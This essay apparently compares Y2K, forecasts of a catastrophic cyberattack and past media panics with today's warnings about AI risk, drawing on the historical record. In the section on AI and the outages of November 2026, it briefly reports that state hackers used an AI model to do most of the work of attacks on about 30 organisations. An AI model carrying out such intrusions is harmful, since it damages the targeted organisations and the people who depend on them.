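| Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers | 83 used dates, and about 3 of those had a fault |

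Other faults appeared in everyday use before 2000. About a tenth of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing those cards for a while. In the last days of December 1999, card machines supplied by the British bank HSBC started rejecting customers' cards because the machines checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

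The failures after midnight were mostly small. Eight hundred slot machines stopped in Delaware, a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process data from its intelligence satellites for two and a half hours. Payments of $50 million under Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, were a day late because of a Y2K problem with electronic transfers through a bank.

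The most serious case on Thomas's list went unnoticed for months. From January 2000, a computer program used by nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, which are important in estimating the risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. A health visitor in Yorkshire discovered the error after noticing an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

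These lists are unreliable and could include too many failures or too few. The Senate committee could not check every report or confirm that Y2K was the cause, and its examples include a 911 system that failed during an upgrade on 30 January. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's conclusion that there were no major problems anywhere. But organisations had little reason to admit faults they had already fixed. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had found some there. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Bennett as saying that many people abroad were simply embarrassed.

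### The preparedness paradox

In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells a parable about a German town that hears, just before the year 1000, that rats are coming. The town hires rat preventers at great expense. When no rats appear, the city fathers are ashamed of having been frightened, and they call in the preventers to explain why so much money was spent on rats that weren't there.

The parable, in which preventers can take credit for a town that never had any rats, illustrates the preparedness paradox. Koskinen said the quiet new year showed that the Y2K work had succeeded, and sceptics said it showed that the work had been unnecessary. The quiet cannot show which side was right, because one would expect it whether engineers had repaired a dangerous fault or the fault had never been dangerous.

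*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that managers had little to gain from doing less about the Year 2000 problem. Waiting could save the company some money, but a manager who waited and was wrong could be fired and sued. Nobody was likely to blame managers for doing too much, because they could always say the repairs had worked. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had called the scare exaggerated before 2000, thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries spent so much more than others.

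Koskinen described the same pressure in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview published by the State Department's International Information Programs. He said that if a company's systems had failed in January, its managers could hardly have defended themselves by pointing to the money they had saved. He was defending the spending, but his point also supports Quiggin's explanation.

There is some direct evidence that people held back good news. Umpleby reports that a manager of a large British project privately expected the effects to be small but didn't tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get the changes made. Thomas admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to make sales. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

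Company directors dislike waste, but they dislike it even more when theirs is the only firm in the industry to fail. Brown and Campbell had also expected firms with only a few large competitors to copy one another's spending, because they could pass the cost on to customers if everyone paid it. These incentives weaken a popular defence of the Year 2000 spending. Representative Stephen Horn, who had led the House's hearings, argued that boards would never have let companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars, Computerworld reported.

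### What if they had done less?

Sceptics can accept that the fault was real. Quiggin agreed that organisations should repair critical systems that had to run continuously, but thought they should have left most others alone and fixed whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". His main evidence is that countries and small firms that did little to prepare had little serious trouble, and that there was also little during 1999.

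Quiggin's best example of a country that prepared late is Italy, where the official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. The committee's head later estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Yet Italy got through the new year about as well as the United States. Quiggin says that most of Eastern Europe and the poorer countries ignored the problem almost entirely, and that little went wrong there either.

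Defenders reply that these countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries still used gauges and manual controls that did not use dates. This explanation works for poor countries but not for Italy, which had plenty of computers. Quiggin points out that a rich country with older machines should, if anything, have had more trouble.

Italy did more to prepare for the Year 2000 problem than its reputation suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), sponsored by the United Nations and funded by the World Bank, compared countries' spending per telephone line, using the number of lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems each country had. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 a line and Italy $97. But Americans had been spending since 1995. If the Commerce Department's total of $100 billion is right,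 the United States spent about $580 for each of its 172 million lines. Italy probably spent little before 1999, so the gap in total spending per line was perhaps six to one.

Even that gap doesn't show that Italians repaired only a sixth as much, because the price of repairs had collapsed. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of code on a large business computer, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automatic tools reduced it to a few cents. Late starters also knew where to look. Engineers had spent about a year establishing that lifts were safe, and after that nobody else needed to test them. Suppliers had corrected their products, and multinational companies had repaired their own systems in every country where they worked. According to the Senate committee, many countries also did a great deal in the last two months of 1999, although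 much of this was setting clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, didn't wait too if late starters could get the same result so cheaply. The only answer is that somebody had to go first. Koskinen said that large banks had millions of lines of code and could never have finished if they had all waited until 1999, and federal agencies that started in 1995 were still working in mid-1999. This justifies an early start for American banks more than for Australian schools.

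The evidence from small firms is stronger. The President's Council had worried about America's 23 million small businesses, many of which had made few preparations, but it heard of relatively few failures among them. It suggested that firms had fixed their problems quickly without telling anyone. Quiggin answered that this was what he had recommended. Some small firms did suffer for having done nothing. Shops that had not installed a free update to their card software charged customers more than once, and a trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts. These nuisances hardly justified checking every computer in the country. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalled 25 years later that when he sat on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, the official advice was to check everything, including microwave ovens.

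Quiggin's third argument is about timing. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. That leaves 65% for all other years, so 2000 could bring at most

$$\frac{65}{35} \approx 1.9$$

times as many failures as 1999. Since 1999 had produced no failures of critical systems, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also none. Writing as John Q (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, he added that many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they finished their repairs.

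This was a good forecast and a fair criticism of people who were still predicting disaster in late 1999. It is a much weaker criticism of the money already spent, because by then the largest organisations had repaired many of their most important systems. Brown and Campbell also noted that the errors before the date tended to affect forecasting and scheduling. A business can often manage without these for a few days, but a payroll program that fails on payday is more urgent.

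At least one leap year caused a serious date error, although Quiggin also argued that leap years must always have caused date errors and nobody had heard of a serious one. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero. Its program needed a positive number, so the system shut down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to override the same fault by hand.

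The best evidence comes from tests that turned a system's clock forward to show what would have happened without a repair. Los Angeles County examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped, including those that paid staff and benefits. This figure comes from Koskinen, who had an interest in it, but it is consistent with the many faults that programmers found in payroll, insurance and banking software. Large organisations that depended on such software would probably have had serious trouble without repairs.

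Tests also showed that the most frightening part of the warning was wrong. Many people feared that the billions of small chips inside machinery would stop power stations and factories, with no practical way to repair them. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Most of the chips turned out not to use the date, and a chip that "failed" a test often just recorded the wrong year while the machine kept working. Failures were also less likely to spread from one industry to the next than people had feared, because companies had more spare capacity and more ways of working by hand.

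People therefore probably averted real harm from Y2K in the large business and government systems that handled dates all day, though that harm would have been closer to months of unpaid wages and wrong bills than to the end of civilisation. The fears about embedded chips, most small firms and the general collapse that North predicted were false alarms. Koskinen's claim that "the world as we knew it would end" if everybody had stopped work in early 1998 goes well beyond this evidence. He was thinking mainly of closed stock markets and banks that couldn't calculate what they owed, and even then programmers would have worked day and night to restart them.

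The Down's syndrome tests show the main weakness of fix on failure, which is that someone has to notice a fault before anyone can fix it. People can repair a cash register as soon as it breaks, but the hospital program gave wrong answers while it seemed to be working perfectly.

It is still unknown how much of the several hundred billion dollars spent on the problem was wasted, and there was very little checking for a sum that large. Nobody compared similar organisations that had spent different amounts and counted what went wrong in each. Australia's official report was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. The American council's report was about 30 pages long, not counting appendices, and mainly described the council's own work.

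### Is AI the new Y2K?

People who think AI fears are exaggerated often cite Y2K. PJ Media's columnist put it on a list of panics that came to nothing. Thomas complains that others also use it to dismiss warnings about climate change. The comparison fits predictions that aircraft would fall from the sky, but it leaves out the faults that engineers found and repaired.

Loeb draws a different lesson from Y2K, which he regards as a challenge that people successfully met. He says we cannot infer from it whether AI will end the world. He is interested in how a dull decision about saving memory became a danger to whole countries because computers had since spread into everything else. Companies are now building AI into banks, telephone networks and the oil and gas industry, also to save money. Loeb asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards might cause trouble in thirty years. He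 adds that people who refuse to use AI may still come to depend on it, just as people without a computer depended on computers in 1999.

This is a sensible use of the case, since it relies on the part of Y2K that really happened. But Loeb also suggests looking at these everyday risks instead of "End of Days scenarios", and Y2K gives no particular reason to choose one over the other. The people who repaired payroll systems in 1999 were right to ignore North because tests had shown he was wrong about the chips, not because his prediction was dramatic.

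Y2K also differs from the AI extinction warning in ways that make it a poor guide to the danger or the remedy. Everybody agreed on the Y2K fault, which could be shown with simple subtraction. In January 1997, Britain's standards body reduced the solution to four rules, one of which was that 2000 must count as a leap year. Experts disagree about whether AI has such a fault at all, and they cannot test for it as they could for Y2K, by setting a computer's clock forward.

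The Year 2000 problem also had a fixed deadline, which helped managers get funding and let people check most of the forecasts within a few weeks of 1 January 2000. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI gives no date, and forecasts of when dangerous AI might arrive differ by decades.

Finally, programmers knew how to fix the Y2K bug. The work was tedious and expensive, but it needed no new science, and each company that did it protected itself from losses. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet knows how to give a very capable AI the goals its makers intend. If they are right, spending as much on AI as the world spent on Y2K might not be enough, and people could not wait for a failure before fixing it, an approach that worked well for small businesses in January 2000.

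## Did the predicted catastrophic cyberattack arrive?

While engineers were repairing the Year 2000 fault, American officials warned that an enemy might deliberately shut down the same banks, power stations and telephone networks. They called this an "electronic Pearl Harbor", after Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. Hackers have since blacked out parts of Ukraine, caused fuel shortages in the United States and disrupted hospitals badly enough to contribute to deaths. But nobody has carried out the single crippling attack the officials described.

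### From Schwartau to Panetta

Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, warned Congress of an electronic Pearl Harbor in 1991. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* dates the phrase to June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch used it, but it was at least five years old by then. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that terrorists wouldn't need to blow up the World Trade Center, because they could shut down the American banking system from Libya, Tehran or Pyongyang. According to Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Toffler also quoted a former intelligence official as saying that $1 million and 20 people would be enough to "shut down America".

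Nobody had much evidence that a catastrophic cyberattack was coming. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff statement *Security in Cyberspace* (1996) reported little data on the threat but called what was known "extremely disturbing". Two years later, a group of hackers called L0pht told senators that a small, skilled team could shut down communications and utilities. Peter Neumann, a computer security expert, agreed. According to the U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-614*, he thought it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" to make people pay attention.

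The most detailed forecast appeared in the 2010 bestseller *Cyber War* by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. In their scenario, refineries explode, chemical plants release chlorine gas, aircraft collide and trains derail, all within fifteen minutes. Several thousand Americans die. The power stays off because the attack has wrecked generators, and cities run out of food. Clarke and Knake wrote that several countries could already do this. Others went further and described cyberattacks as a threat to global civilisation.

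Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, was more careful in October 2012, giving no date or death toll. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), a speech in New York, he warned that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said a "cyber Pearl Harbor" would combine several such attacks with a physical one, and that a cyberattack could be as destructive as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people.

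Panetta's main example was Shamoon, a virus that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company that August. The attack was serious, but the oil kept flowing. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* complained that the speech's newly declassified information had been public for two months.

Panetta wanted Congress to set security standards for power plants, waterworks and pipelines. Thierer reduces such arguments to three steps: a catastrophic attack will happen one day, the country will be vulnerable to it unless the government regulates networks soon, and so the government should regulate them comprehensively. Someone could accept that a catastrophe is coming and still doubt that a particular law would prevent it.

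### The missing evidence

Sceptics had been checking the figures since the 1990s. One of the most widely quoted was that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* explained in 1998 where this came from. A Pentagon agency had received about 500 reports of incidents and believed that people reported only 0.2% of them, so it calculated

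$$\frac{500}{0.002} = 250{,}000.$$

The 0.2% was a guess, and the computer scientist who had led the investigation of a well-known break-in called the total bogus. The article also pointed out that a 1997 report had urged the government to invest $580 million in computer security, and that one of its main authors was an executive at a company that sold such security. But the article was too dismissive of computer viruses, predicting that probably nobody would notice if someone launched a few extra during a war.

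*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) made the best-known case that officials were inflating the threat. Brito and Watkins compared the warnings with the argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials had anonymously claimed to The New York Times that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the story as evidence. Brito and Watkins saw the same pattern in a 2009 Wall Street Journal report that foreign hackers had penetrated the power grid. Its only sources were anonymous intelligence officials, but The New York Times cited it in a favourable review of Clarke and Knake's book.

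Much of the book's public evidence was weak. Clarke and Knake suggested that a computer worm had helped cause the North American blackout of 2003, but official investigators had ruled out malicious software and blamed causes including overgrown trees touching power lines. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, but three separate investigations traced it to soot and dust on insulators. Most of the other evidence concerned attacks that flood a website with requests until it stops working, which Clarke and Knake themselves called primitive. They said better evidence was lacking because attackers were saving their best weapons.

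Brito and Watkins made an exception for Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Anyone could examine its code, and they wanted officials to support their other claims with evidence as good. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on Princeton University's CITP blog, disputed their conclusion that the threat was exaggerated.

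The demand for public evidence was reasonable, but the comparison with Iraq has held up only partly. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, whereas foreign hackers did get into American infrastructure. In February 2024 US agencies announced that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies thought the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. Clarke and Knake had made a similar claim about China in 2010, though they described hidden programs ready to destroy equipment rather than hidden access.

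### Would a city fall apart?

Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could destroy a country's infrastructure, then asked whether society would collapse. Military planners between the world wars had predicted a similar collapse from bombing. They thought modern cities depended on so many connected systems that air raids would quickly cause panic and paralysis. When blackouts in New York in the 1930s caused little disorder, the planners replied that a deliberate attack would be different.

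Lawson concluded that a cyberattack was unlikely to make a society collapse, since even the destruction of whole cities had not done so. Britain, Germany and Italy generated more electricity during the Second World War than before it. Within a day of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors had restored power to some areas, and staff of the city's 12 banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments. Decades of research on disasters have found that panic is rare and that most people help one another. During the 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people, New Yorkers directed traffic themselves.

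Lawson also thought that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack could itself do harm. Before the Second World War, dread of German bombers had helped persuade British leaders not to confront Hitler sooner. Lawson worried that talk of cyberwar would encourage military and centralised responses to what was mostly crime and espionage, when it would be better to help local people and organisations recover from failures.

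Lawson's evidence is strong against predictions of social collapse but weaker against predictions of mass deaths, since bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people in cities that kept working. Even short blackouts can kill people. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a 2020 CSIS commentary by James Lewis, says no one died in the 2003 blackout, but Lawson cites a report of up to eleven deaths. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later compared death records and estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

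A much longer blackout followed Hurricane Maria in 2017, when parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in the first six months, though the storm itself caused some of them. Hackers who kept the power off for that long might kill thousands of people without causing any panic.

The emphasis on infrastructure may also have distracted officials from other kinds of attack. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and leaked them before the presidential election. The essay *Cyber Pearl Harbor* reports that many people have since blamed 25 years of doom scenarios for keeping the United States focused on the wrong threat. In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) expect the next surprise to begin with something as seemingly harmless as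 an email.

### The worst incidents so far

The following incidents are among the most serious for which there are reasonably good public accounts.

| Incident | Main effects | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts, 2015 and 2016 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours in 2015; part of Kyiv lost it for about an hour in 2016 | No reliable total |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A Russian program wiped computers at companies around the world | $10 billion (White House) |
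| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast closed for about five days | $4.4 million ransom, partly recovered; no reliable total |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Pharmacies and hospitals across the United States could not process payments for weeks | About $3 billion (its owner, UnitedHealth) |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | A security company's mistake crashed about 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion to large US companies (the insurer Parametrix) |
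| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | The carmaker stopped production for about five weeks | £1.9 billion (Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre) |

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid came closest to the classic forecast. In December 2015 Russian hackers took over operators' screens at three electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A year later the hackers used a program that could operate the switches automatically, but crews again restored power quickly.

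NotPetya spread much further than its makers probably intended. They hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had reached multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk, which had to reinstall 45,000 computers. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, considers the White House's estimate of $10 billion in damage the most credible, although he once offhandedly put it at $8 billion.

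Johansmeyer found 24 attacks since 1998 that harmed many victims and cost at least $800 million each in 2025 dollars. One was NotPetya, and nine of the others cost at least as much. He admits his figures are rough, since some come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses. *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer) puts the cost of attacks by states at $40 billion over 26 years, or about $1.5 billion a year. Hurricane Harvey alone caused about $125 billion of damage in 2017. By contrast, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has imagined an attack on the financial system that would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, about 350 times as much as NotPetya.

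His list leaves out attacks on single companies, even costly ones, so it misses much of the everyday harm. The attack on Colonial Pipeline shows how far that harm can spread. Criminals used a stolen password to get into the company's business computers and demanded money to unlock them. The company closed the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers made the fuel shortage worse by rushing to fill their tanks. People behaved somewhat less calmly than Lawson's research might suggest, though society did not collapse.

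Evidence from hospitals has since contradicted Lewis's 2020 claim that no one had ever died from a cyberattack. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared American hospitals before and after criminals locked their computers. They estimated that from 2016 to 2021 these attacks killed between 42 and 67 older or disabled patients covered by Medicare. In June 2024 an attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals forced doctors to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to one patient's death.

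The biggest disruption in the table was an accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose software protects companies from hackers, sent its customers a faulty file that made Windows computers crash whenever they started. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in a little over an hour, but customers had to repair many machines one at a time.

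### AI and the outages of November 2026

AI has made it much easier to find the flaws that hackers use. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program used on billions of devices, before the faulty version was officially released. A year later Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Defenders and attackers can both use AI to find flaws, so each discovery starts a race to repair the flaw before someone exploits it.

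That race caused some damage in late 2026. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA's outage.

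As in July 2024, the known causes had more to do with ordinary faults and maintenance than with an enemy, though many people might have taken such a week for the start of a cyber Pearl Harbor.

### A film, a directive and a law

Fear of hackers began to shape policy well before anyone spoke of an electronic Pearl Harbor. In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. NORAD's screens show a Soviet attack that exists only in a simulation, an error that had actually occurred in 1979. President Reagan watched the film and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

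In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive that gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including some that held no classified information. Many members of Congress disliked giving a spy agency that much influence over civilian systems, and a 1987 law moved responsibility for most of those systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

Congress passed its first computer crime law in 1984. The House committee behind it cited the film *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 broadened the law. The problem was real, since teenagers from Milwaukee had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in 1983. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that disrupted perhaps a tenth of the internet, and two years later a jury convicted him under the 1986 Act.

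The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to a computer without making clear what that meant, and Congress later extended it to almost every computer connected to the internet. Some prosecutors argued that breaking a website's rules was enough. In 2008 they used the Act against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who helped create a false MySpace profile to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict because the same reasoning would make criminals of the many people who ignore terms of service.

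In 2011 prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, with downloading millions of academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. The charges, most of them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, eventually carried a maximum of 50 years in prison, although prosecutors had discussed a plea deal of about six months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before trial. His family partly blamed the prosecution, but nobody can establish how much it contributed. The Act also discouraged independent researchers from looking for security flaws, because a company could threaten to sue them or report them to the police.

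In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act that *WarGames* had helped to inspire, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a car's number plate in a police database. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse information they are allowed to see. The majority wrote that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". In 2022, 36 years after the Act was passed, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge researchers who test security in good faith.

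The later warnings had less effect on legislation. Stone argues in *How Leon Panetta’s ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ warning shaped Cyber Command* that the 2012 speech influenced American military strategy for years. But a month after the speech, the Senate blocked the bill Panetta wanted, and President Obama settled for voluntary standards. Binding rules tended to follow real failures. Congress made reliability standards for the power grid compulsory after the 2003 blackout, and regulators added cybersecurity to them. Pipeline companies got compulsory rules only after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

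### How accurate was the forecast?

The single attack that Clarke and Knake described, with thousands dead and the power off across the country, has not happened so far. Toffler's claim that a few people with $1 million could shut down America looks like a false alarm. Government Executive's *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'* (2003) already quoted Lewis as saying that there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since he first saw the phrase in 1995, but no headlines about cyberterrorism. The general warning that dependence on computers would let attackers do serious harm did come true, but through many separate attacks, mostly by criminals who want money. The victims have included hospital patients and companies far from any war.

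Defenders may have helped prevent a catastrophic cyberattack. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials and the Slovak security firm ESET found a program inside a Ukrainian power company that was set to open circuit breakers at a fixed time. Officials said about two million people would have lost electricity. This is good evidence that a blackout was averted, because ESET could examine the code. But Ukrainian crews had ended earlier blackouts caused by cyberattacks within hours, so this one might also have been short.

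Luck has helped too. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Somebody had added it after spending about two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer. The altered tool had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly ones used for testing. If nobody had noticed, the attacker might eventually have gained access to a huge number of servers.

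Another explanation, Lewis argues, is that the few countries able to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack don't want to, because the United States would probably identify them and retaliate. Russia's war in Ukraine suggests that hacking may also be a poor way to cause lasting damage. Since 2022 Russia has had strong reasons to destroy the Ukrainian power grid and little to fear from further Ukrainian retaliation, yet its missiles and drones have done far more damage than its hackers. That doesn't show what China could do to the United States in a war over Taiwan, the kind of conflict American officials believe Volt Typhoon was preparing for.

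## Were the fears about media and children borne out?

People often dismiss warnings about AI by listing past panics, which usually include the fear that some new medium would corrupt or damage the young. Those fears were about minds and morals, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. Some of them also had some basis, and others are still unresolved, so people are wrong to assume they were all baseless.

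### How a media panic runs

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner coined the term "media panic" for a moral panic about a new medium. In Drotner's account, newspapers and broadcasters start and spread the debate. The debate is emotional, and people treat the medium as wholly good or wholly bad. The participants are mostly adults, often teachers, clergy or critics with a professional stake, and they worry about the medium's effect on children's minds. When a newer medium arrives, the old one becomes respectable and people forget they feared it.

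Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, adds politicians and scientists to this picture. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and that many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Many parents today would be glad if their child listened to a radio play instead of using a phone. Orben, a psychologist, thinks these panics keep repeating the same four stages, and compares them to the labours of Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder uphill for ever.

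1. Panic creation: a medium spreads quickly among children, and people connect it with a change that already worries them, such as youth crime. They tend to assume that it affects every child in the same way.
2. Political outsourcing: politicians gain attention by defending children against an industry, which is easier than tackling inequality. They leave it to scientists to find the answer.
3. Wheel reinvention: researchers have no theory that carries over from the last medium, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the medium as a whole harms children as a whole. Only later do they ask which children, which content, and whether troubled children seek the medium out.
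4. No progress, new panic: the better studies come too late to guide policy, because the medium has become part of daily life. Then a newer medium appears, and the research starts again.

Orben doesn't dismiss the worries. She thinks somebody will eventually invent a really harmful technology, and researchers who always answer too late would fail to catch it. As with the fears about privacy, the fact that people stopped worrying about radio doesn't prove Preston was wrong.

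### Wertham's case notes

In 1953, Americans bought about 6.5 comic books per person, and more than 90% of children read them. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham used case studies of young patients to argue in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that crime comics helped turn children into delinquents. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in The New York Times, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics the same year.

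Researchers could not easily check Wertham's case studies until 2010, when the Library of Congress opened his papers. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science, compared his notes with his book. The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry* describes what she found. Wertham had divided the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what seemed to be five boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for a 13-year-old girl's truancy without mentioning that she belonged to a gang and had a reading disability, or that he had never met her. He linked a boy's sexual abuse of a younger child to Batman, although the boy preferred other comics and the other child had previously assaulted him. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley's conclusion that Wertham "manipulated, overstated,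 compromised, and fabricated evidence".

Congress passed no law against comics, but publishers feared it might and adopted a strict code of their own. CBLDF's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) reports that the code nearly destroyed horror and crime comics. CBLDF is a group that defends comics against censorship, but few historians would dispute this claim.

Tilley showed that Wertham had not proved his case, but not that comics were harmless. The publishers' code was a rough test of his theory, because it removed most of the comics he objected to. Juvenile courts were still busier at the end of the decade than in 1954. Comics can't have been a main cause of delinquency, and Wertham's warning about crime looks like a false alarm.

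### What television did to test scores

Researchers have better evidence on television because American cities got their first stations at different times. This was partly because the government stopped issuing licences between 1948 and 1952 while it dealt with interference between stations. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, used these delays to test whether watching television before school age had harmed children's learning.

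They used test scores from a 1965 national survey of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city that got television in 1954, the oldest pupils had spent their preschool years without it, while the youngest had grown up with it. In a city that had television by 1948, both groups had grown up with it. If early viewing did harm, the gap between younger and older pupils' scores should have been less favorable to the younger pupils in cities that got television later. This comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference between the cities.

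Each extra year of preschool television raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 of a point on a test scaled like an IQ test. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be slightly harmful, but the economists could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, or half a point, per year.

The effect depended on what television replaced. It was most positive for children whose mothers had not finished high school or whose families did not speak English at home. For children with highly educated parents, it was smaller and may have been negative. Gentzkow and Shapiro stress that they studied only 1950s programmes and preschool viewing, and did not measure effects on violence or obesity.

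The fear that television would stunt young children's minds did not come true for the average child of the 1950s. The other great worry was violence, and the evidence on it is weaker. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* found that boys who, according to their parents, had watched violent programmes before school age reported more aggression 11 years later. Their families may also have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the programmes caused the aggression.

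### Do violent games make children violent?

Researchers have studied violent video games far more than comics, and they still disagree. One reason is that aggression is hard to measure. In the most common laboratory test, players can punish an opponent with blasts of noise. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) notes that more than 125 papers had used this test and that researchers had scored it in more than 155 ways. With so many options, a researcher can easily find one that gives the expected result.

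Przybylski and Weinstein avoided this problem by preregistering their study, which means publishing the plan of analysis before collecting the data. They asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 which games they had played most in the past month and for how long. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up whether each game had an official violence label. Parents or carers rated the teenagers' behaviour, for instance whether they often fought or bullied others. The link between violent games and aggression was practically zero.

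*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed the study's data with different measures and did report a link. Przybylski and Weinstein can fairly be criticised for adjusting for how aggressive the teenagers said they were in general, because if games make teenagers more aggressive, that adjustment would hide some of the effect. But even before any adjustment, the correlation in their data was only about 0.08.

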